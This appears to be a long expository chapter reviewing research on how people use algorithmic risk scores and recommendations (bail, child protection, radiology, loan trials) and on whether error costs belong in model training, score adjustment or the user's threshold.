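A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' decisions with and without a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without it. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of missing court, new crime and new violent crime, along with a recommendation. The next table uses case counts from an earlier version of the study (Ben-Michael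 and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cases where the recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Cases where judge and recommendation disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before and decided no more accurately. Measuring agreement alone would not have shown the last two results.

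Nobody tried letting the recommendation decide by itself, so the trial gives only a range for how well that would have worked. Here a false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released without it, and a false negative is releasing someone without bail who does. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was better than the recommendation alone if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. That ratio corresponds to an optimal threshold of 64%, so anyone who would require cash bail only when the probability of a new crime is above 64% should prefer the judge. For people with lower thresholds, the overall result is ambiguous. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and never found clear evidence in favour of the recommendation.

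The ratio matters because following the recommendation would mean requiring cash bail more often, which would produce more false positives. Anyone who considers unnecessary bail a serious harm, rather than a minor inconvenience, will mind that.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that most judges rank defendants worse than an algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas in Dane County the recommendation was cash bail for about 36% of defendants and the judge required it from about 25%. The assessment might rank defendants better than the judge and still give worse decisions if the rule that turns scores into recommendations is too strict. The trial can't show whether worse decisions would come from the ranking or from the rule.

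The analysis covers a single judge and only interim data, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to detention, since some defendants pay and go home.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. They found a few, all with high risk scores and a warning about violence. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by 1 percentage point.

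### Better outcomes without more obedience

Child protection visits are meant to prevent harm, but the child with the highest predicted risk isn't always the one a visit would help most. Suppose a visit would reduce one child's risk of serious harm from 40% to 38%, and another's from 10% to 5%. Visiting the second child would prevent more harm, because it lowers the risk by five percentage points rather than two.

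*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, with about half of the trial's 4,681 children, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The model's data came mainly from the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the current allegation, which the workers had just heard.

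The workers used the tool, recording a score in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions where one was available. But they didn't investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. If the trial is judged only by how closely decisions followed the score, it might look like a failure, or like a case of the automation neglect seen in radiologists.

The children nonetheless did better when the team had access to the scores. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The number of children in the worst 1% on that measure fell by about 60%, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

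Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The teams' notes support this, since they contain more discussion of family structure and changed circumstances. Investigations shifted towards children who were later found to be in greater danger and away from healthier ones. If this explanation is right, many workers who departed from the score were using private information or sensibly judging where a visit would do the most good.

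The trial provides stronger evidence that access to the score helped than of why it helped. Hospital visits are an indirect measure of abuse, and many cases of neglect never lead to a hospital visit. The trial also had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Grimon and Mills used simulations to conclude that workers with the tool would do better than the tool alone, and simulations are weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

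Supervisors used risk scores differently in a newer trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026). The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

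The benefit came with stronger action on high scores in one county but not in the other. The decisions and outcomes also differed. The Colorado teams chose whom to investigate, while the Northampton supervisors chose which cases to examine more closely. Fewer later reports may mean less abuse, but there may also be fewer reports about a child who has moved into foster care because the child no longer lives at home. Neither trial supports using agreement with the score as a measure of success.

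### Why doctors may need different cutoffs

When some doctors diagnose an illness far more often than others, making them all use the same cutoff can backfire if they differ in skill. Autor (2026), in *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, describes a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 3,199 radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 4.7 million cases at American veterans' hospitals. The radiologists worked without risk scores, and a patient's radiologist depended largely on who was on call.

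The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. For each extra percentage point of patients diagnosed, the share of patients with a missed case was about 0.3 points higher. Different thresholds alone can't produce that pattern, because among equally skilled radiologists, those who diagnosed more often would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues estimate that skill accounts for 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia and 78% of the variation in how often they miss it.

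The radiologists were fairly similar to each other in how they weighed missed cases against false positives. On average, they acted as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad as a false positive, which means a probability threshold of 13%. The middle 80% of radiologists had thresholds between about 11% and 15%.

But a radiologist has to turn that probability into a cutoff for how suspicious an X-ray looks, and the right cutoff depends on skill, measured as the correlation between the radiologist's impression of an X-ray and the patient's true condition. The two columns in the next table are for radiologists near the bottom and top of the skill range. The table is calculated from the study's formula and estimates, with a missed case counted as 6.7 times as bad as a false positive.

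| | Skill of 0.76 | Skill of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff for the impression, in standard deviations | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Patients diagnosed at that cutoff | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Probability of pneumonia at that cutoff | 13% | 13% |
| Probability of pneumonia at the other radiologist's cutoff | 16% | 7% |
| Cost of errors at the best cutoff, in false positives per 100 patients | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| Added cost of using the other radiologist's cutoff | 0.3 | 0.5 |

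The less skilled radiologist should diagnose more patients, because a vague impression makes a dangerous miss more likely. If a hospital made both radiologists use the higher cutoff, the less skilled one would leave some patients untreated whose risk was well above 13%. If both had to use the lower cutoff, the more skilled one would treat patients with a risk of only 7%.

Either policy does a little harm in this example. The difference in skill matters at least 20 times as much as using the other radiologist's cutoff. A hospital that standardised cutoffs would make things slightly worse and would not reduce the difference in skill.

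The two radiologists should still use the same *probability* threshold, 13%, if each type of error is equally serious for all patients and both radiologists can judge the probability accurately. They should also use the same cutoff for a calibrated score when they have no other information. But once they add their own reading of the X-ray, the more skilled radiologist should depart from the score more readily.

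These estimates rely on assumptions about how impressions vary, and on missed cases being discovered later. The researchers had to infer false positives because hospital records don't directly show them.

### When advice changes what an error costs

Advice can change how bad an error is for the person who makes it, as well as what that person believes. The discussion so far has included only the effect on beliefs. A doctor who ignores a recommendation and turns out to be wrong may face more blame, or feel more regret, than one who made the same error without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess model this as *recommendation-dependent preferences*, in which an error is worse for the decision-maker if it came from departing from the recommendation.

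In the earlier example, the doctor's loss was 9 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment. This version adds a loss of 5 for any error the doctor makes by going against the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Cost of a needless treatment | Cost of a missed case | Doctor's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Treat | 1 | 14 | 6.7% |
| Don't treat | 6 | 9 | 40% |

A recommendation to treat hardly changes the threshold, because the harm from a missed case was already large, but a recommendation not to treat raises it to 40%. The doctor will then leave a patient with a 30% risk untreated, even though the expected harm to the patient is 2.7 without treatment and 0.7 with it. The doctor is reasoning correctly, because leaving the patient untreated is the best choice for the doctor given the blame at stake.

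This can look the same as automation bias, since in both cases the user follows advice too often. Asking users for their own estimate of the probability helps to tell the two apart. A user with automation bias gives a probability too close to the model's, while this doctor correctly says 30% and still doesn't treat.

Kentucky provides evidence that recommendations affect decisions even when they come with no new prediction. According to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, the state's bail judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. That month they also began receiving recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cutoff. Albright used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. For defendants near the cutoff, a lenient recommendation increased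 lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%, although, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, the predictions had not changed.

Albright considers the results consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is slightly different. In their model, ignoring the recommendation makes an error worse, whereas in Albright's explanation, following it makes an error less bad for the judge. Both would lead judges to release more people after a lenient recommendation, so the rise in lenient decisions is consistent with either explanation. Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation, such as how much risk the authorities consider acceptable.

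Whether this shift is an improvement depends on the judges' original threshold. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many Virginia judges admitted that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. If fear of blame had made judges too strict, protection from blame would bring their decisions closer to the public interest, but if their strictness was right, that protection would make them too lenient.

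Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders may have had the same effect. The state introduced them to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, and no score was an official reason to shorten a sentence. But sentences became shorter on average, because judges were more lenient with low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges from political blame for leniency, although they couldn't test this directly. Judges may instead have concluded that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

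*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The more natural explanation is a temporary change in the consequences judges faced for an error, since they are unlikely to have learned something about these defendants and forgotten it after the election.

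A score can also change the user's priorities, even without any threat of blame. In experiments by Green and Chen, seeing risk scores made people give risk more weight in their decisions. Learning that a particular defendant is dangerous should also affect the decision, but by changing the user's beliefs rather than the weight they give to risk. A risk score gives the chance of a new crime but no estimate of what detention would do to the defendant's job or family, so the user may pay less attention to those effects. The new weighting is a mistake if the user would reject it on reflection, but it may be an improvement if the user had been neglecting risk before.

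Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments such as Green and Chen's carry over to complex social policy settings. In their own trial, seeing the scores did not lead caseworkers to investigate more high-risk children. It probably would have if the scores had simply made caseworkers care more about risk.

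## Where to put the error costs: in training, in the score or with the user

A doctor who reads a calibrated score has to account for the error costs by choosing a threshold. Engineers can do this for the doctor by training the model on the costs or by adjusting its scores afterwards. In experiments by Autor and colleagues, adjusting the scores worked somewhat better. But the difference is small compared with the harm caused when nobody applies the costs, or when the engineer and the user both do.

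### Two ways to include the costs

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the outcomes. The usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes is cross-entropy. An ill patient with a score of s adds −ln(s) to it, and a healthy patient with the same score adds −ln(1 − s). At a score of 20%, an ill patient adds 1.61 and a healthy one adds 0.22.

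Weighted training multiplies the loss for ill patients by a weight w, equal to c_FN/c_FP. When a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, an ill patient scored at 20% adds 14.5 to the loss instead of 1.61. Because low scores for ill patients add so much to the loss, training pushes all the scores up. Engineers can get a similar effect by resampling the training data so that each ill patient's record appears nine times.

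For patients whose true risk is p, the average weighted loss is

−w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

and it is smallest when

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Without weights, w is 1 and the best score is p, so unweighted training encourages calibrated scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls a loss with this property "preference-free". With w = 9, a patient with a 10% risk should score 50%. In general, the formula multiplies the odds by w, which moves the optimal threshold t* to 50%.

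Adjustment after training uses the same formula at a later stage. The engineer trains the model without weights, takes the calibrated score p, and converts it into an adjusted score:

p_w = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If a model learned everything it could from its data, a given patient would get the same score from both methods. Real models learn only part of it, and the weights can affect which part.

### Choosing and learning

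Autor and colleagues divide a model's task into *learning* (telling cases apart) and *choosing* (turning what it has learned about a case into a score). The formula shows that weighting the training loss by the user's costs leads to the right choice of score, but also changes how much the loss falls when the model learns something new. Engineers who train this way usually assume that it helps with both learning and choosing.

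Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a model is trained with that weighting. It should then give a patient with a 1% risk a score of 50%, one with a 20% risk a score of 96%, and one with a 50% risk a score of 99%. Distinguishing a 20% risk from a 50% risk barely changes the score, so it barely reduces the loss. If only ill patients counted towards the loss, a model could reach the lowest possible loss by scoring everyone at 100%, without learning anything.

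For example, a model that scores a group of patients at 20% could learn to split the group into two equal halves, with risks of 10% and 30%. Without weights, the split would reduce the average loss by 0.032 per patient. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, it would reduce the loss by only 0.003. Training changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so such unequal weights give a network much less guidance towards the features that separate these patients. Making both weights larger would not help, because engineers would have to make each training step smaller to compensate.

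The weights don't make learning less rewarding everywhere, though. Splitting a group with a 0.5% risk into halves at 0.1% and 0.9% reduces the loss about 40% more with these weights than without them. A doctor with a 1% threshold might welcome this, because they would treat patients at 10% and 30% anyway and the hard decisions are near 1%. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could be best where the early stages of learning are very easy. Their theory therefore explains how weights could do harm, but we can only find out whether they do through experiments.

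### The X-ray and photograph experiments

Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label such as pneumonia or "no finding". They trained a standard image network on 70% of them and tested it on another 20%. In weighted training, one condition counted 99 times as much as any other label. They also trained the same network without weights and adjusted its scores afterwards with a version of the formula for several conditions, multiplying each condition's probability by its weight and dividing by the total. They trained each version five times because chance affects every training run.

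They also fine-tuned a network on two standard photo collections, with extra weight on the hardest class for the network, which was cats in one collection and maple trees in the other.

The table compares the methods on two measures, averaged over the five runs. Weighted loss is the number that weighted training is designed to reduce. Classification utility counts correct final answers, giving 99 times as much credit for those in the emphasised class.

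| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Every X-ray label, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
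| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave the lower weighted loss in every row. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower on average, and it was lower in every run and at every stage of training. This is surprising, because a model trained to reduce a particular loss ought to be the best at reducing it.

Final answers improved much less than the loss did. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and rose by less than 1% for the photographs. Autor and colleagues expected smaller differences here, since two different scores often lead to the same answer.

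Even the improvement for pneumonia is based on few patients. About 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so the test set probably contained only 50 or 60 cases, and each counted 99 times. Utility ranged from 0.284 to 0.296 across the runs with weighted training and from 0.296 to 0.318 with adjustment, so the worst adjusted run only tied with the best weighted one.

The experiments also don't prove that the weighted networks learned less. The researchers adjusted only the unweighted scores, so the weighted networks may have told patients apart equally well but produced badly scaled scores. An engineer could fix that by recalibrating the scores and still keep weighted training. Lost learning is a more serious problem because patients with different risks may get the same score, and no adjustment based on the score alone can separate them again. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this *grouping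 loss*.

### How much weighted training costs elsewhere

Earlier research mostly suggested that the choice between the two methods mattered little. Elkan argued in 2001 that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples had little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof (2003) compared resampling, changing the costs and moving the threshold in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, so none made the classifiers better at telling cases apart.

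In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) tested many combinations of training and decision rules on nine real datasets. They concluded that the way costs enter the final decision generally matters more than the loss used in training.

Weighted training also does little harm when the model answers only one yes-or-no question. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained pneumonia detectors with weights of 7 to 3, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. They then tested how well each detector could do on each of the three weighted losses after rescaling its scores optimally for that loss.

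| Loss used for judging | Trained at 7 to 3 | Trained at 9 to 1 | Trained at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The detector with the mildest weights did best on every loss, including the ones that the other detectors were trained on. This comparison corrects the scaling of the scores, so it is better evidence of lost learning than the larger experiment. The pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.0014) but would hardly matter to a hospital, because on the 99-to-1 loss, training at 99 to 1 was only 0.4% worse than training at 7 to 3. Autor and colleagues suspect that the harm grows with the complexity of the task, which would explain the 7% difference when their networks had to choose among many conditions.

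Some engineers go further and give each training example its own cost. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested several such methods and found that none consistently beat ordinary training on real datasets. The differences were small, and some favored ordinary training. Training on the costs clearly helped only on a synthetic dataset.

Weights do help in some cases. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses networks in which engineers retrain only the last layer, and measures the error rate for the class the model handles worst. Weights reduced that error rate when the two classes were only mildly separated, and increased it when they were far apart. However, the weighted model was compared with an unweighted model that had its own cutoff, so this doesn't show that weights work better than adjusting the scores afterwards.

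A better argument for weights applies to models too simple to match the true risks. Such a model has to be wrong about some patients, and weights can influence which ones. Decisions improve if the weights make scores more accurate near the threshold, even if scores far from it become less accurate. Dominitz and Manski's finding that it can be better to choose a flawed model and its threshold together is consistent with this argument. The argument is weaker for large neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit complicated patterns.

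### Somebody has to adjust the scores

The advantage of unweighted training disappears if nobody adjusts the scores. In an appendix, Autor and colleagues show that the unadjusted pneumonia scores from unweighted training do clearly worse than the scores from weighted training on both weighted loss and classification utility. The paper plots this comparison as curves and gives no numbers for the unadjusted scores.

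Autor and colleagues use this result to answer an alternative explanation for their findings. In classical statistics, unweighted estimates are more precise than weighted ones when all observations are equally noisy, so precision might explain the advantage rather than rewards for learning. They reply that unweighted scores should then do better even without adjustment. This reply isn't convincing, because a score that leaves out the costs will do badly on a weighted loss however precisely it estimates the risk.

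Using a 50% threshold on calibrated scores is the same mistake for a doctor as setting a model to output the most probable answer from unadjusted scores. Provost warned researchers in 2000 that using standard classifiers on imbalanced data without adjusting the threshold "may well be a critical mistake". The warning applies equally to a hospital that gives doctors calibrated probabilities and assumes they will work out the threshold themselves.

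In the example of 1,000 patients, w is 9, and the formula turns scores of 2%, 20% and 70% into 15.5%, 69% and 95.5%. The next table shows the total cost for doctors with three different thresholds.

| Doctor's threshold | Calibrated scores | Scores adjusted with w = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 378 | 858 |
| 25% | 678 | 378 |
| 50% | 678 | 378 |

The doctor with a threshold of 50% now treats the middle group, and the total cost falls from 678 to 378, the lowest possible. The same happens for the doctor with a sluggish threshold of 25%. But the doctor who correctly applied a threshold of 10% to the calibrated scores, and keeps using it, now treats all 1,000 patients, at a total cost of 858.

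That doctor counts the error costs twice. The adjustment has already multiplied the odds by 9, and the 10% threshold applies the same factor again. The doctor therefore treats anyone whose true risk is above 1/82, or about 1.2%, which would make sense only if a missed case were 81 times as bad as a needless treatment.

Double counting can happen even if the engineer never thinks about error costs. Engineers often use weights or resampling because one outcome is rare, so that ill patients as a group count as much in training as healthy ones. With 142 ill patients and 858 healthy ones, each ill patient gets a weight of 858/142, or about 6. The scores of 2%, 20% and 70% then become about 11%, 60% and 93%. A doctor who takes these for probabilities and applies the correct threshold of 10% will again treat everyone.

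The damage is easy to reverse for anyone who knows the weight. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, recover the probability p from a weighted score s by running the formula backwards:

p = s / (s + w(1 − s))

With w = 9, the correction turns a score of 69% back into 20%. In their pneumonia detectors, the weighted scores were far from the observed frequencies of the disease, but the corrected scores matched them closely, even at a weight of about 99 to 1. Unlike ordinary recalibration, the correction needs no additional data, but it assumes that training raised the scores as much as the theory predicts. An engineer should check this assumption on held-out cases.

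With several conditions, some ways of setting the costs permanently destroy information. Suppose two lung diseases need the same treatment, and the engineer gives full credit for naming either one when a patient has either. The resulting scores depend only on the combined probability of the two diseases. If a new treatment later makes the distinction important, no formula can recover the separate probabilities from those scores.

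### When weighted training beats calibrated scores

Weighted training can be the better choice if users won't apply the costs themselves. Suppose it raises the lowest attainable cost for the 1,000 patients from 378 to 404. Nobody has measured this increase. It is based loosely on the 7% difference in loss for pneumonia, which need not mean a 7% difference in the cost of decisions.

Let m be the share of doctors who use a threshold of 50% whatever the scores mean. The others use the right threshold for whichever scores they see. With calibrated scores, the average cost is

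378 + 300m

because each doctor who keeps 50% pays 678 instead of 378. With weighted training, the right threshold is 50%, so everyone pays 404. The two are equal when m = 26/300. Weighted training therefore beats calibrated scores once about 9% of doctors keep a threshold of 50%.

If weighted training raised the attainable cost by only 0.4%, as results from the pneumonia detectors with a single yes-or-no question suggest, the break-even share would be 0.5%. In a hospital where even a few doctors use a 50% threshold by default, the loss from weighted training would then be much smaller than the loss from leaving doctors to account for the error costs.

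Weighted training is still never better for those doctors than having the designer adjust the scores of an unweighted model. Adjusting the scores gives them the same convenient threshold at an error cost of 378. Weighted training might make sense if a hospital could buy only a finished model that nobody could adjust, but converting a score takes one line of code.

The result depends heavily on whether the other doctors notice that the scores have changed. If they keep applying a 10% threshold, they treat everyone, at an error cost of 858. Weighted training then beats calibrated scores only if more than 64% of doctors keep a 50% threshold. For adjusting the scores afterwards, the figure is 62%. Telling users whether the scores already account for error costs can therefore matter far more than which of the two methods is chosen.

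A smaller adjustment can sometimes serve both groups of doctors. With w = 5, the scores become 9%, 56% and 92%, and doctors with thresholds of 10%, 25% and 50% would all treat only the upper two groups of patients, at a cost of 378. This works because the example has no patients with a true risk between 2% and 20%. A threshold of 10% on these scores corresponds to a true risk of 2.2%, and a threshold of 50% to a true risk of 16.7%. In a hospital with many patients between 2% and 20%, doctors using either threshold would make mistakes.

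If a designer knows that all users apply the same threshold t, the right adjustment multiplies the odds by

w = [t / (1 − t)] / [t* / (1 − t*)]

For users with a threshold of 25% and a t* of 10%, this gives w = 3. The experiments on thresholds give little reason to expect such uniformity. People differ, and their thresholds move when costs or probabilities change, though usually too little.

### Costs that differ between users or change over time

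If a hospital decides that a missed case is 18 times as bad as a needless treatment instead of 9, the best threshold falls from 10% to 5.3%. An engineer who adjusts scores after training only has to change one number. With weighted training, the engineer can retrain the model or multiply the odds of its existing scores by 2. Multiplying the odds takes little work, but it can't add any distinctions that the model failed to learn because of the original weights.

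Perez-Lebel and colleagues list other situations that favour adjusting afterwards: the costs may be unknown during training, the model may be too expensive to retrain, or the engineer may have access to it only through another company's interface. The last two are common with large pretrained models. Many organisations use these models for different purposes, so one set of training weights could not suit them all.

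Adjusting scores after training can also handle costs that differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment is about 5.5 times as bad as refusing an honest one when the payment is $100, and 25.5 times as bad when it is $1,000. If both payments have an 8% probability of fraud, adjusting each score by its own cost ratio raises the scores to 32% and 69%. An employee who refuses payments scoring above 50% would then correctly approve the smaller payment and refuse the larger one. Training the model doesn't require the amounts at stake.

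This works for the bank because its computer has the size of each payment on record. A designer can't adjust a score for preferences that only the user knows, such as how much a patient fears surgery. The user then needs a calibrated probability and has to apply the error costs themselves.

Sometimes users differ so little that the designer can ignore the difference. According to Autor, radiologists at American veterans' hospitals weighed a missed case 6.7 times as heavily as a false positive on average, with a ratio of 5.6 at the 10th percentile and 7.9 at the 90th. If a designer adjusted everyone's scores with w = 6.7, the right threshold on the adjusted scale would be about 54% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 46% for one at the 90th. Using 50% for both would lead to mistakes only for patients whose adjusted scores fell between those two thresholds.

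If the profession as a whole underestimated the harm of a missed case, adjusting scores with its average ratio of error costs would build the same mistake into the system.

### Training a model around its users

A more ambitious approach is to include the user's behaviour in the training loss, along with the costs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a user who either accepts a model's recommendation or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the task alone takes effort, which costs λ, and gives the right answer with probability a. A rational user who trusts the model's stated confidence should accept whenever it is at least

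a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose a user is always right when working alone, and the penalty is 0.5 for effort and 1 for a mistake. The user should then accept recommendations with a confidence of at least 75%. The model's accuracy below that level makes no difference, because the user ignores those recommendations. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to improve the recommendations the user would accept, even if the ignored ones got worse.

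They tested the idea with these values on two synthetic and four real datasets, covering credit risk, recidivism and deaths in intensive care. They used two types of model on each dataset, which gave 12 comparisons with ordinary training. *Expected* utility, the measure used in training, rose in 10 of them. But *empirical* utility, the payoff the simulated users would actually have earned, fell on all four real datasets with both types of model.

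The two measures differ because a correct recommendation counts for less in expected utility when the model is less confident in it. If recommendations are right 80% of the time and have a stated confidence of 80%, accepting them earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, which is better than the 0.5 from solving the task alone. But under the training measure, a correct recommendation is worth 0.6 and a wrong one −0.6, so the average is 0.36, which is below 0.5. A model trained on this measure can therefore improve its result by lowering its confidence until the user stops accepting its recommendations, even though the user was better off with them.

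This seems to have happened on the larger credit dataset and the recidivism dataset. After retraining, both measures of utility were exactly 0.5, the same as the simulated user earns by doing every case alone. The models' accuracy fell from around 70% to around 50%. On the credit dataset, ordinary training had given the user a real payoff of about 0.575, so retraining removed the entire benefit of the advice.

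Bansal and colleagues tested whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch by reducing each real dataset to its two most informative features and searching exhaustively for the best linear model. The mismatch remained. When they searched instead for the model with the highest empirical utility, utility on new cases from the real datasets rose by at most 0.007, and on the two credit datasets it fell slightly. Training on the right measure may therefore help, but this experiment doesn't show a substantial benefit on real data.

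The approach also depends on describing users correctly. Bansal and colleagues assume that users are rational, believe the model's stated confidence and are equally accurate on every case. Suppose engineers train a model for users who accept recommendations above 75% confidence, but the real users accept them above 60%. These users will follow recommendations between 60% and 75%, where training did not reward accuracy.

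*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) points out that people trust a model more when it agrees with them, but gain most from one that is right where they are wrong. The paper proves that a single model can't always do both, even if engineers train it with the user's behaviour in mind. It proposes an adaptive system that combines specialised models, each less accurate alone than a standard model. In its experiments, the system raised the accuracy of people's final decisions by up to 9% over a standard model, and by 6% over a single model trained for team performance.

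These gains suggest that training a model around its users can work when their behaviour is described accurately enough, but that behaviour may change as they get used to the system. If doctors who once used a threshold of 50% learn to apply 10%, an engineer can restore calibrated scores by reversing the adjustment formula, but a model trained around the doctors' old habits may need retraining.

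## What to show the user: a probability, a category or an adjusted score

Designers can also leave the model unchanged and show users the full probability, a category such as "high risk", or an adjusted number. A category contains less information than the probability, so someone who combines information correctly and applies the right threshold can never gain from seeing only the category. But loan specialists in one experiment made better decisions with two categories than with the full probability. They had no useful information of their own, and the two kinds of error were equally bad. When either of these conditions doesn't hold, the same kind of display can make decisions worse.

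### How hiding information can help

Suppose a loan officer approves applicants who are more likely than not to repay. The model has used everything in the application, so the officer should follow its score, but instead averages it with their own estimate. If the officer's estimate is 40% and the model's score is 55%, the average is 47.5%, and the officer wrongly refuses the loan. The officer would approve this applicant only if the model's score were above 60%.

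Suppose the officer sees only whether the score is above 50%, and scores above 50% average 75%. The officer's average then becomes 57.5% for every applicant above 50%, so the officer approves them all, including those scored between 50% and 60%.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) calls a range like 50 to 60% a *disagreement region* because the user and the Bayesian benchmark would act differently on the same information there. Coarsening pools these scores with neighbouring ones where the two agree. The strong cases make the pooled category convincing enough that the user acts on the marginal ones too.

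Pooling can also make decisions worse. If the officer puts an applicant at only 20%, they would still approve when they saw a score above 80%. With two categories, their average for such an applicant in the upper category is 47.5%, so they refuse, even if the applicant's score is 90%. Whether pooling helps overall depends on how often each situation arises.

### Where to put the cut

If the designer knew the user's own estimate for each case, some two-category display would always beat the full score for a user who updates incorrectly. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove this under mild assumptions about how users interpret categories. Suppose a user wouldn't act without the model. If they give the score too much weight, they act on scores that are too low, and dividing the categories at the right score corrects the mistake completely. If they give it too little weight, the upper category may not persuade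 them to act, and the designer then has to raise the cut until the average score above it is high enough to do so.

Designers rarely know what the user thinks about a case. Moving a cut that applies to everyone changes the category of cases near it. It also changes which users follow the category, because "above 70%" is stronger evidence than "above 50%". This second effect hardly matters if few users are close to switching between following and ignoring the category, and if the cases where users follow it resemble the rest. The best cut is then close to what Dreyfuss and Hoong call the AI-only boundary, the threshold for someone who knows only the model's score. If the scores are calibrated, this is the optimal threshold, t*.

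The rule is useful because the designer doesn't need to know which bias users have. But it only covers where to put the cutoff once the designer has chosen to show two categories. A designer who doesn't know the user's own estimate can't tell from the theory whether two categories are better than the full probability.

### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists read summaries of real applications to the lender Home Credit and decided which to approve. After ten practice decisions, each made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw the model's probability of repayment. In the other three, the application came with a message saying whether that probability was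 above 30%, 50% or 70%, with a different threshold in each condition. Each correct decision earned them 10 cents, so the right threshold was 50%.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Full probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model 82%. Accuracy with the cut at 50% was 4 percentage points higher than with the full probability and 6 points higher than with no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong write in their introduction that the cut closed 40% of the gap between the full probability and the Bayesian benchmark, but by their accuracy figures it closed about a third (4 points out of 12).

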